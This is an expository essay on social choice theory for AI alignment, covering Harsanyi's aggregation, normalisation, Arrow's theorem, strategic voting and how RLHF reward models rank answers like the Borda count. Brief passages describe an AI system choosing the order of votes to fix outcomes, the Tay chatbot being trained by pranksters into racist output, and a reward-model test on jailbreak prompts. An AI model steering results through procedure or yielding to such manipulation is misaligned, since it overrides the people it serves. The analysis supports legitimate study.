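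No method avoids the problem entirely. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) describes the economist Philippe Mongin's result that when people differ in their probabilities as well as their tastes, the collective ranking cannot satisfy both the Pareto principle and the axioms of rational choice. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) averages people's beliefs before adding up their utilities, so it sometimes overrides a preference everyone shares. Averaging would put the chance of a red cake at 50%, so the bet would be worth only 15 to each person and the robot would split the cake. That seems better here, but if Alice had seen the cake being baked, averaging would give Bob's guess too much weight.

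### Comparing one person's gain with another's

In the shared home, the totals were 20 for parties at any hour (P), 17 for quiet after eleven (Q) and 10 for quiet all day (R). Adding points this way assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Suppose the system multiplies Chloe's numbers by three, so that P, Q and R are worth 0, 15 and 30 to her. She still likes Q as much as a coin toss between P and R, and would make the same choices as before. But the totals are now 20 for P, 27 for Q and 30 for R, so the home gets quiet all day.

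More generally, if the system multiplies Chloe's utilities by *k*, the sums are 20 for P, 12 + 5*k* for Q and 10*k* for R. P wins if *k* is below 1.6, Q wins if it is between 1.6 and 2.4, and R wins if it is above 2.4. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with all three rules. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes, interpersonal comparisons enter his result through the weights, and here the weights determine which option wins.

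This affects an argument Russell has made for adding up utilities. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* how Russell answered the charge that alignment means giving machines one universal set of values. Russell said that an AI maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect a plurality of values. For example, an action that affected only Chinese people would reflect their supposed communitarian values, and one that affected only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism.

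Russell is right about actions that affect only one group, as long as nobody outside it has preferences about how its members live. The outsiders' utilities are then the same for every option, so the relative weight of the groups doesn't affect the choice. Russell is also right that any decision-maker would have to make trade-offs when an action affects both groups, but the sum doesn't determine the trade-off until someone has chosen the weights. Russell adds that a person's right to life should always outweigh someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. A plain sum does not guarantee this, because enough fervent believers could outweigh one life. He therefore needs either a separate limit or a filter on preferences about other people.

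Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial chooser must act as if comparing people's utilities, even without the facts needed to compare them objectively. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if outcomes are ranked impartially, so that swapping two people's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse, the theorem implies that everyone must have the same utility scale. But to use that scale, the home system would have to know when Chloe and Ana are equally well off.

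There are several ways to compare benefits across people, each with its own assumptions. One counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice, so more sensitive people count as gaining more from the same improvement. Health economists use another, estimating how many people would have to receive a small benefit to balance a larger benefit for one person. This second method cannot independently support adding up well-being, because it already assumes that adding it up is right.

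### The sum, the minimum and the product

Instead of the sum, a designer could use the minimum, which goes by whoever does worst, or the product, which multiplies everyone's utilities together.

| House rule | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: parties at any hour | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Q: quiet after eleven | 17 | 5 | 180 |
| R: quiet all day | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Q wins under both alternatives, even if Chloe's numbers triple. Tripling her utilities can't change the product's ranking, because it triples the product for every option. But the product does depend on where zero is. If everyone's zero were 10 points lower, P would score 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 and Q would score 16 × 16 × 15 = 3,840, so P would win. The minimum is sensitive to both the zero and the units, because using it requires identifying who is worst off.

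The sum, product and minimum rules belong to one family. For positive utilities, the general formula averages *U*^ρ across people and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the sum does. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the *n*th root of the product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. *GTAlign* (2025) trains assistants using the product form, taking the square root of the product of a score for the user's welfare and a score for the model's. Scores of 9 and 1 give √9 = 3, while scores of 5 and 5 give 5, although both pairs average 5.

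Because the minimum and the product protect whoever does worst, they must violate one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the residents could also adopt a fourth rule worth 1 to each of them. A coin toss between P and R gives each resident an expected utility of 5, so all three prefer the toss to the fourth rule. A system that scored final outcomes by the minimum or the product would choose the fourth rule against their unanimous preference, because that rule scores 1 while P and R, and therefore the toss, score 0. If the system instead applied either formula to expected utilities, the toss would score higher than both P and R, which violates the independence axiom in the same way as Diamond's coin toss. Someone who agrees with Diamond may accept that violation.

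Choosing between these rules can also be seen as choosing a unit. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) count utilities as comparable if some common change, such as adding *t* units of a particular good, raises everyone's utility by *t*. They show that Harsanyi's sum, the product and a sum on rescaled utilities all add up utilities in some common unit of this kind. The product fits because maximising it is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that such a unit measures how people feel, and a shared unit can still be unfair. If the unit were the pound and Chloe were poor, so that she could pay only £2 to gain a point while Ana could pay £10, Chloe would count for a fifth as much as Ana.

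### Putting everyone on one scale

Normalisation rescales people's utility functions to a common measure before combining them. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. It turns Chloe's tripled numbers back into 0, 0.5 and 1, so the sums are 2 for P, 1.7 for Q and 1 for R, and P wins again. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this stops people from gaining influence by reporting enormous utilities. But people can still misreport the values in between. If Chloe claimed to like Q as much as R, Q would score 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2 and win.

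An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this criticism to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose someone proposes banning all visitors, which is worth −10 to Ana and Ben and 9 to Chloe. All three would rather have quiet all day. But the proposal doubles Ana's and Ben's ranges, so P, Q and R are now worth 1, 0.8 and 0.5 to each of them. The new sums are 2 for P, 2.1 for Q and 2 for R, so the home gets quiet after eleven.

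Scaling over every conceivable option, instead of only those on offer, would avoid this. Peitler and Schlag show that either version of range normalisation follows from plausible axioms, depending on which of Arrow's conditions the designer relaxes. They use an example by the economist David Pearce to show why options that aren't on offer can matter. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under option *x* and 1,000 under option *y*. A fifth child would die under *x* and be cured under *y*. If only these two options count, each of the four gives *x* a 1 and *y* a 0, and *x* wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the four dies, the extra toy barely changes their scores, and *y* wins easily.

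*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) argues for giving everyone an equal say by equalising the variance, which measures how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average. The paper concentrates on a parallel problem, how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other. A utility function over *n* options can be represented as a point in *n*-dimensional space. A person who is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where every coordinate is the same, and has no influence on the sum. The ordinary distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so putting everyone at the same distance gives everyone the same variance. Under other definitions of distance, however, the same argument supports range normalisation or a third method,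 which equalises the average distance from the median option.

The paper objects to range normalisation because it ignores everything between the best and worst options. Suppose Ana can imagine utopias and catastrophes, so the choice between parties and quiet covers only a millionth of her range. The same choice covers the whole range of a zealot who thinks any noise after eleven is as bad as anything could be, so the zealot would outweigh nearly a million people like Ana on this question.

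Variance normalisation makes little difference in the shared home, because the standard deviations are nearly equal (4.11 for Ana and Ben, 4.08 for Chloe). Over a series of decisions, however, rescaling separately for each one can produce cycles, so the paper recommends a single scale for all decisions, while accepting that this is harder to use. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that when variance normalisation is used to combine moral theories, it can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices.

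### The person who wants exactly one thing

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay by Cederborg, describes a hypothetical powerful AI that gives the utility functions of billions of people the same variance and maximises the sum. Cederborg argues that a person who gives the highest utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others would control this AI, even if everyone else considered that option the worst possible.

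To see why, suppose someone gives their favoured option a utility of 1 and the other *n* − 1 options 0. The average is 1/*n* and the variance is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*), so the standard deviation is about 1/√*n* when *n* is large. Dividing the utilities by the standard deviation puts the favoured option about √*n* above the rest. Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a standard deviation of ½, so their good options are only 2 above their bad ones. The single-option person therefore outweighs about √*n*/2 such people, which is five billion if *n* is 10²⁰ and all eight billion people on Earth if *n* is about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

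| What the scaling equalises | Gap for the single-option person | Gap for someone who likes half the options | People outweighed if *n* = 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | About √*n* | 2 | About 5 billion |
| Average distance from the median | *n* | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

The problem disappears when there are few options. If a single-option person moved into the shared home and cared about only one of the three rules, variance scaling would give them a gap of 2.1, less than Ana's 2.4. But Cederborg argues that a powerful AI chooses among an astronomical number of possible futures, including which AI to build next. Varying only the number of votes each person gets in a future AI, from 0 to 10²⁰, produces more than enough options for the problem to arise.

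One reply is to give the options different weights. The 2020 paper on normalisation weights them by how likely the decision-maker was, before seeing any evidence, to face them. If the favoured option had a weight of 1%, the gap would be about 10 and the person would outweigh only five others. But an exact plan for the world would have far less weight. Treating similar futures as one option would increase the weight, but it would also erase the differences the person cares about.

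A stronger reply is that hardly anyone is completely indifferent between all the other options. Suppose the person also has ordinary likes and dislikes among them, with a standard deviation of 1% of the distance between the favoured option and the average of the rest. The gap after scaling can then be no more than about 100, so the person outweighs about 50 people instead of five billion. Cederborg's example therefore depends on an obsession that leaves almost no room for other preferences. Among billions of people, someone might still have such an obsession, and a system that relied on reported preferences would give everyone a reason to fake one.

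### Utility monsters

Without normalisation, a person with very strong preferences can dominate the sum. Nozick used the term "utility monster" for a being who gains enormously more than others from whatever it gets. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* argues that if everyone else's utilities are held fixed, a high enough utility for the monster would make the total as large as you like. The philosopher Nebel replied that this needs an assumption beyond Harsanyi's premises, for example that utilities have no upper limit. A limit would restrict the monster's influence on the total but might not stop it from dominating. If the monster's utility range were a thousand times Ana's, it could still outweigh hundreds of people like her.

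Range normalisation would give the monster no more weight than anyone else, but it would do the same to a person in serious need. Suppose a heart condition makes noise much worse for Chloe, so that P, Q and R are worth 0, 25 and 50 to her. The plain sum is now 20 for P, 37 for Q and 50 for R, so the home is quiet all day. Range normalisation turns her numbers back into 0, 0.5 and 1, so the parties resume. To treat Chloe and the monster differently, the system would need evidence about their lives beyond the shape of their preferences.

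A system can also keep the sum but limit how badly anyone can do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise total welfare while limiting harm to individuals or groups, and illustrates them with people's real preferences on topics such as kidney allocation and chatbot replies. In the original shared home, a floor of 1 point per person would rule out P and R and leave Q. Setting a floor still requires judging what counts as equally bad for different people. If a fourth resident who valued Q at 0 moved in, no rule would meet the floor, and the system would again have to decide whose loss mattered least.

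## Voting on the options

Adding up utilities and setting welfare floors both require someone to compare one person's loss with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons had no place in collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes his view that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. A designer who agrees can have the home system use only each resident's ranking of the house rules and ignore how strongly residents feel about them.

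When the residents vote on two rules at a time with their original preferences, Ana and Ben outvote Chloe on every pair, so parties at any hour (P) beats both quiet after eleven (Q) and quiet all day (R). But with other preferences, a majority vote may not produce a winner.

### A majority cycle

Suppose the residents now rank the rules as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
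|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P | Q | R |
| Ben | Q | R | P |
| Chloe | R | P | Q |

Chloe's ranking is unusual but not irrational. Perhaps she would sleep at her sister's if there were parties at any hour, whereas under Q she would stay home and put up with the noisy evenings.

Ana and Chloe prefer P to Q, Ana and Ben prefer Q to R, and Ben and Chloe prefer R to P. Every rule loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though each resident does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

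A cycle gives power to whoever decides the order of voting. If the home votes on two rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, if the first vote is P against Q, P wins but then loses to R. Starting with Q against R makes P the final winner. An AI system that ran the votes could therefore pick the result by choosing their order, even if it read everyone's preferences correctly.

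### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He considered a fixed, finite group of people who each rank the same options, with ties allowed, and a rule that turns their rankings into a collective result. He wanted the rule to meet five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. Three options have 13 possible rankings, including ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
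- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

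Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

The cycle above shows how the proof works. A group is decisive if the collective ranking places one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. By the weak Pareto condition, the three residents together are decisive. If Ana and Ben are decisive without Chloe, the collective ranking must place Q above R, because both of them do. If it also places P above R, Ana has got her way against Ben and Chloe, who both prefer R. Otherwise, P must be below Q, and Ben has got his way against Ana and Chloe, who both prefer P. By independence, whoever won alone would win that pair again whatever people thought of the third option. A further step shows that this person also decides every other pair, which makes them a dictator. Similar reasoning reduces any larger decisive group to one person.

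### What each way out gives up

One way out is to give up unrestricted domain. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be lined up so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if an odd number of people have such preferences, majority voting produces a ranking without cycles. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when people are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line. The residents' original preferences are single-peaked when the rules are ordered from noisiest to quietest, and the median favourite is P.

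Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options along a line makes the cyclic preferences single-peaked. Someone with single-peaked preferences over three options never ranks the middle one last, but in the cycle each rule is somebody's last choice. Discussion sometimes makes people's preferences closer to single-peaked, so a house meeting might remove the cycle. Discussion is less likely to help when a decision combines several issues, such as noise, guests and cleaning, because the options may not fit on a single line.

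Rules that use an option's position in the whole ranking, such as the Borda rule, violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. This may not matter much. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that "irrelevant" is a misleading word for some of the information this condition excludes. For example, Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, so voters' opinions of him could reasonably affect whether we say they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush.

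Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more than rankings. Sen showed that the rule must also compare utilities between people, so measuring each person's utilities on a separate scale is not enough. Harsanyi's sum makes these comparisons and meets all five conditions once they are restated for comparable utilities. It violates independence in Arrow's original sense, because tripling Chloe's utilities can change the winner without changing anyone's ranking.

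Grades need less information than utilities. Suppose the three residents with cyclic preferences grade the rules instead of ranking them.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Ben | Poor | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Chloe | Acceptable | Poor | Excellent |
| Median grade | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

Q now wins. With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in 2012 that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But the method requires people to mean the same thing by "good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if their standards might differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

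Lottery methods assign each option a probability instead of producing a collective ranking. In the cycle, for example, maximal lotteries would give each rule a one-in-three chance. *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* describes letting people vote on lotteries as well as on definite options. Like the gambles used to measure utilities, these votes would show how strongly Ana prefers each rule on her own scale, but not how her scale compares with Chloe's.

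Weakening the social ordering condition is less promising. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, some group always has special power. The collective ranking follows this group when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict collective preference that goes against their own. If every conflict is treated as a tie, everyone belongs to this group.

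Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, every voting rule breaks at least one of his conditions for some combination of rankings. It does not show how often this happens. The political scientist William Riker concluded from results like Arrow's that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

The theorem also leaves room for considerations other than preferences. Suppose Paul favours a transfer of money from Peter to himself, and Peter opposes it. A rule that meets the independence condition can support the transfer if Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and oppose a similar transfer if Peter is poor and Paul is rich. The preferences are the same in both cases, but the rule treats them differently because the transfers have different effects on inequality.

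### A majority with nothing to fear

Even when majority voting gives a consistent ranking, the result can be terrible. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that always picks the option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote among billions of people. In this scenario, 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice", all else equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting the minority as much as possible wins every vote, so the AI does this. Letting people vote on lotteries would not help, because the majority would win those votes too.

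The bloc wins even if its members barely care. Suppose that out of every 100 people, the 51 in the bloc each gain 0.1 units of welfare from the persecution and the other 49 each lose 100. The gains total 5.1 and the losses total 4,900, but the bloc still wins the vote 51 to 49.

In ordinary politics, the same majority would probably leave the others alone. Voters elect people to offices with limited powers, and nobody can suddenly oppress nearly half the population without loss or risk. If persecution carried a 1% chance of a civil war in which each member of the majority would lose 100 units, the expected loss to each would be 1 unit, ten times the gain, so they would vote against it. An AI powerful enough to prevent all resistance would reduce the risk of war to zero, and the same people would then vote for persecution even though they were no more hostile than before.

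One reply is to filter out malice before the vote, as Harsanyi proposed. That would deal with this case, but it would not stop a majority from taking the minority's property, because people can want more for themselves without malice. Voting cycles give minorities some protection against this. If Ana and Ben vote to split £90 between themselves, Chloe can offer Ben £50 and keep £40, and Ana can then make a better offer to one of them. The losers of one vote can therefore join the majority in the next. But Cederborg's bloc never splits, so the 49% have nobody to win over.

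Another reply is to let chance decide the final vote. The 51% would then risk losing again, which would give them a reason to compromise. However, Cederborg argues that this would give extra bargaining power to people who want to do the most harm.

Seth Herd, commenting on the essay, doubts that developers will give the first very capable AI systems a goal of this kind, since an AI that follows instructions is easier to build. Cederborg answers that people could later use such an AI to build one that serves a whole group. Another commenter objects that anyone who designs a method of combining people's values must decide how to resolve disagreements, and so builds in their own values. This problem is especially serious with majority voting, because a designer who chooses it has decided that the strength of the victims' objections will not count.

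### Voting dishonestly

Voters can also change the result by misrepresenting their preferences. Suppose the people in the home with cyclic preferences vote on P against Q, then on the winner against R. If everyone votes honestly, P beats Q and R beats P, so Ana gets R, her last choice. If she pretends to prefer Q to P, Q beats P and then R, so she gets Q, her second choice.

Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that changing the voting rule cannot, in general, prevent people from gaining by reporting false rankings. Suppose a rule takes everyone's rankings and picks one winner from at least three options, each of which wins for some combination of rankings. *Strategyproof Mechanisms* states that if nobody can ever gain by reporting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship. Unlike Arrow's theorem, which concerns a full collective ranking, this result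 applies even when the group needs only a winner.

*Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) reviews responses to manipulation, including ruling out troublesome combinations of preferences and making manipulation hard to compute. Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones is an example of the first. Suppose Chloe wants quiet from 9 p.m., Ben from 11 p.m. and Ana from 1 a.m., and the home adopts the median, 11 p.m. Ana cannot make it later by claiming to want 4 a.m., because 11 p.m. is still the middle answer. If the home used the average instead, the same claim would move quiet hours from 11 p.m. to midnight.

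### Learning from people's own work

An AI system may face the same problem when it learns by watching people instead of counting their votes. In one version of the multi-principal assistance game, each person demonstrates what they want, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. Each person wants the best result for themselves rather than the highest sum, so they may have a reason to mislead the robot.

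Fickinger and colleagues apply a later theorem of Gibbard's, which allows for chance, to this game. The theorem implies that the only learning methods nobody can manipulate are random mixtures of two kinds of method. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets one person choose from a set of lotteries.

They also show how easily people can manipulate a common method, in which the robot pools all the demonstrations and tries to match their average features. Suppose Ana wants four hours of music in an evening and Chloe wants none. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot will aim for two hours. If Ana plays eight hours instead, the average rises to four, which is what she wants. With *N* people, the best demonstration is as close as possible to *N* times your ideal minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. A computer can find it quickly even in more complicated settings,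 so computational difficulty offers little protection against manipulation.

Lying does not always help the person who does it. In an earlier experiment on a five-by-six grid, Fickinger and colleagues simulated someone who gave three features of the squares weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration was best for this person when the other person cared only about the first feature, but a misleading one worked better when the other person cared only about the third.

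People are more likely to mislead a system when their demonstrations have no consequences for them. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. They knew Tay was learning from them and could exaggerate freely.

The proposed remedy is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. If *R* is a person's reward from an outcome, that person tries to maximise

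*β* × *R*(own work) + expected *R*(robot's later action),

where *β* measures how much the direct results of their own work matter compared with what the robot does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues call a method collegial if *β* is large enough to make honesty worthwhile.

For example, suppose each resident sets the house rule for a trial period before the system chooses a permanent one. With the original preferences, Ana loses at least (10 − 6)*β* = 4*β* points if she sets any rule except her favourite. Misleading the system can gain her at most 10 points, so she has no reason to lie if *β* is above 10/4 = 2.5. Chloe's next-best rule is 5 points below her favourite, so a *β* of 2 is enough for her.

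Lower values of *β* can still help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. If the other two support different options and neither supports your favourite, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth ⅓ to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, so you gain by lying if that option is worth more than ⅓ to you, which is true for a third of all possible sets of utilities. If voting for an option also gives you its value directly, with *β* = 1, you gain by lying only if twice the value of your second choice is more than the value of your favourite plus ⅓, which is true for a ninth of them. Someone whose options are worth 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05 would lie in the first case but not in the second.

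The method works best when people's own work matters more than the AI's, which limits its use for powerful systems. In the shared home, a trial period of a few weeks would have to matter to Ana two and a half times as much as a permanent rule for honesty to be worthwhile. Longer trials would make honesty more attractive, but the system does not serve the group as long as each resident sets the rule for their own benefit.

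### Rules that leave nothing to gain by lying

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published in August 2026, identifies rules that resist misreporting without requiring people to do any work. It assumes that a person's utility for an AI system's reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, so people differ only in their weights. It also treats each query as a choice between two replies. The system's value to a person is their average utility gain across queries, compared with choosing at random. If Ana values reply A 4 points above reply B and the system chooses A 75% of the time, that query contributes 4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 1 point for her.

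Under these assumptions, a group can safely settle each query by a separate vote. The vote counts only which reply each person prefers. Extra support for a reply never makes the system less likely to choose it, and a unanimous preference always wins. The paper calls this voting by issues and proves that nobody can gain by misreporting. Exaggeration has no effect because the vote ignores how strongly people feel. A false vote can only push the system towards the reply the voter likes less.

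Random dictatorship draws one person by lot and does what that person wants. If the draw picks someone else, your report makes no difference, and if it picks you, honesty gets you your favourite option. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with unrestricted preferences, random dictatorship is the only rule that both removes any incentive to lie and respects unanimity. The linear utilities in the 2026 paper are more restricted, so they allow other rules too. The paper also shows that a designer does not have to hold a draw each time, because a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effects, at least to a close approximation.

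Random dictatorship gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but it can select only an option that is someone's first choice. In the original shared home it gives P a two-thirds chance and R a one-third chance, and it never chooses Q. Chloe's expected utility is 3.33, compared with 5 under the compromise. The paper proves that there is no limit to how far random dictatorship can fall short of the best total welfare. The worst cases involve a few people who care enormously and a large majority who mildly prefer the opposite. Cederborg's 51% bloc is a similar case, since a random draw would still have a 51% chance of choosing persecution.

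Real preferences may be less extreme. The researchers tested the method on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and it lost only a limited share of the best possible total welfare. But in the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, some people would have been better off with random replies. The paper's harm floors prevent this, though they lower average welfare somewhat. The method that uses these floors also maximises a sum of reported utilities, which again gives people a reason to exaggerate.

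Ordinary RLHF comes close to voting by issues in this model if annotators' choices perfectly reflect their preferences. Random dictatorship is protected from manipulation only if the designer fixes each person's chance of selection before seeing any reports. Someone who sends the system a thousand messages then gains no extra influence. This would have removed one of the pranksters' advantages with Tay. But the designer still decides whom to include and how much each person counts.

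The proof also depends on people caring about each query separately. Someone might want an assistant to help both sides of a political dispute or neither. The model cannot represent this preference about a pair of replies, and someone who holds it may have a reason to vote on one query based on how they expect the other to turn out.

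## How training on pooled human feedback settles disagreement

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to all of them, rather than hold a vote on how an assistant should answer. Under idealised conditions, this procedure ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, even if the developers didn't intend it to.

### From comparisons to one score

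In RLHF, annotators pick the better of two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives every answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers *y* to *z* depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance of preferring *y* to *z* = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

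An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen over another if their scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss. Each comparison adds log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) to the loss, where *d* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. A comparison adds 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), if this training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*s* × *r*), where *r* is the answer's score and *s* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

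The loss does not depend on who made each comparison, so fitting one reward model to many people treats them jointly. Someone who labels ten times as much has ten times the influence, as with the home system's log of requests. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as serving a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain the pooled data.

### The voting rule inside the loss

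To see how the mythical user settles disagreements, suppose that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that each answer can have any score at all. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, and let *d* be the gap *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*). The average loss on this pair is

*P*(*y*, *z*) × log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + (1 − *P*(*y*, *z*)) × log(1 + eᵈ).

Its slope with respect to *d* is σ(*d*) − *P*(*y*, *z*), the predicted share minus the actual share. Changing *r*(*y*) changes the gap with every rival at once, so at the minimum these differences must sum to zero across all of *y*'s rivals. The model's predicted average win rate for *y* therefore equals *y*'s actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.

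If we count each answer as tying with itself, which adds ½ to both totals, every answer faces the same opponents. A higher reward then means a higher predicted win rate against those opponents, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in 1929 while studying tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for reward models trained on feedback from people who disagree.

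The Borda winner is always the majority's choice when there are only two answers, but the two can differ when there are three. Suppose that 55 out of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority of 55 prefers A to each of the other answers. But A's Borda score is (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55, B's is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725 and C's is (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225, so B wins. Minimising the loss gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

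| | People who agree | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 55% | 37% |
| A is better than C | 55% | 73% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every pair wrong because a single score for each option cannot reproduce all three percentages. It even predicts that B beats A, when A actually wins more often. It matches only each option's average win rate. For example, it predicts that B wins 63% of contests with A and 82% of those with C, which gives the correct average of 72.5%.

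Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. If the original model gave each answer a one-in-three chance, training with *s* = 1 would give B a 55% chance and A 33%. With *s* = 5, B would get 93% and A 7%.

Reducing the judgments on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model can reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this and treat the dissenting judgments as noise. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first.

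The annotators could also reverse the ranking of A and B themselves. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to (0.45 + 0.64)/2 = 0.545, just below A's 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule gives annotators this incentive to misreport.

### Whose preferences the average favours

The Borda score can also be calculated by averaging across people, with each person contributing the fraction of rival answers they rank below the one in question. For B, 55 people contribute ½ and 45 contribute 1, which again averages 0.725. Nobody can contribute more than 1, so a utility monster has no more influence than anyone else. But Chloe also gets no extra influence if a heart condition makes noise dangerous for her.

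Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of welfare when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it raises average welfare by 9.2 points, but four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so training teaches the assistant to omit it. Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is not always a mistake, since a system that followed the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

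Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda rule tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. B in the example is such a compromise, because nobody ranks it last. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. But the rule doesn't always produce a compromise. With the original preferences in the shared home, parties at any hour would score 0.67 and quiet after eleven only 0.5.

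A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed that training follows the Borda score even when average welfare gives the opposite ranking. They numbered the possible answers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. For answers above 0.8, half of the people valued each at twice its number and the other half at zero. Answer 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than answer 0.7, but its Borda score is lower, at about 0.5 compared with 0.8. The learned scores closely matched the Borda scores.

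The same researchers also ran a test on real data, where the differences came from two standards of judgment rather than two groups of people. In a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

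| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling produced a model that often let helpfulness outweigh harm, although the annotators judging harm had been told to do the opposite. A second model was then trained to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, and agreement about helpfulness was 66.2%. A wide range is a sign that the comparisons conflict, but the conflict could come from two groups of annotators who disagree, two different standards or careless annotators.

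### Near-copies

C could not have won in the example, but adding it changed the winner from A to B. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45. Everyone ranks C directly below B, so C is nearly a copy of B and gives it an easy opponent.

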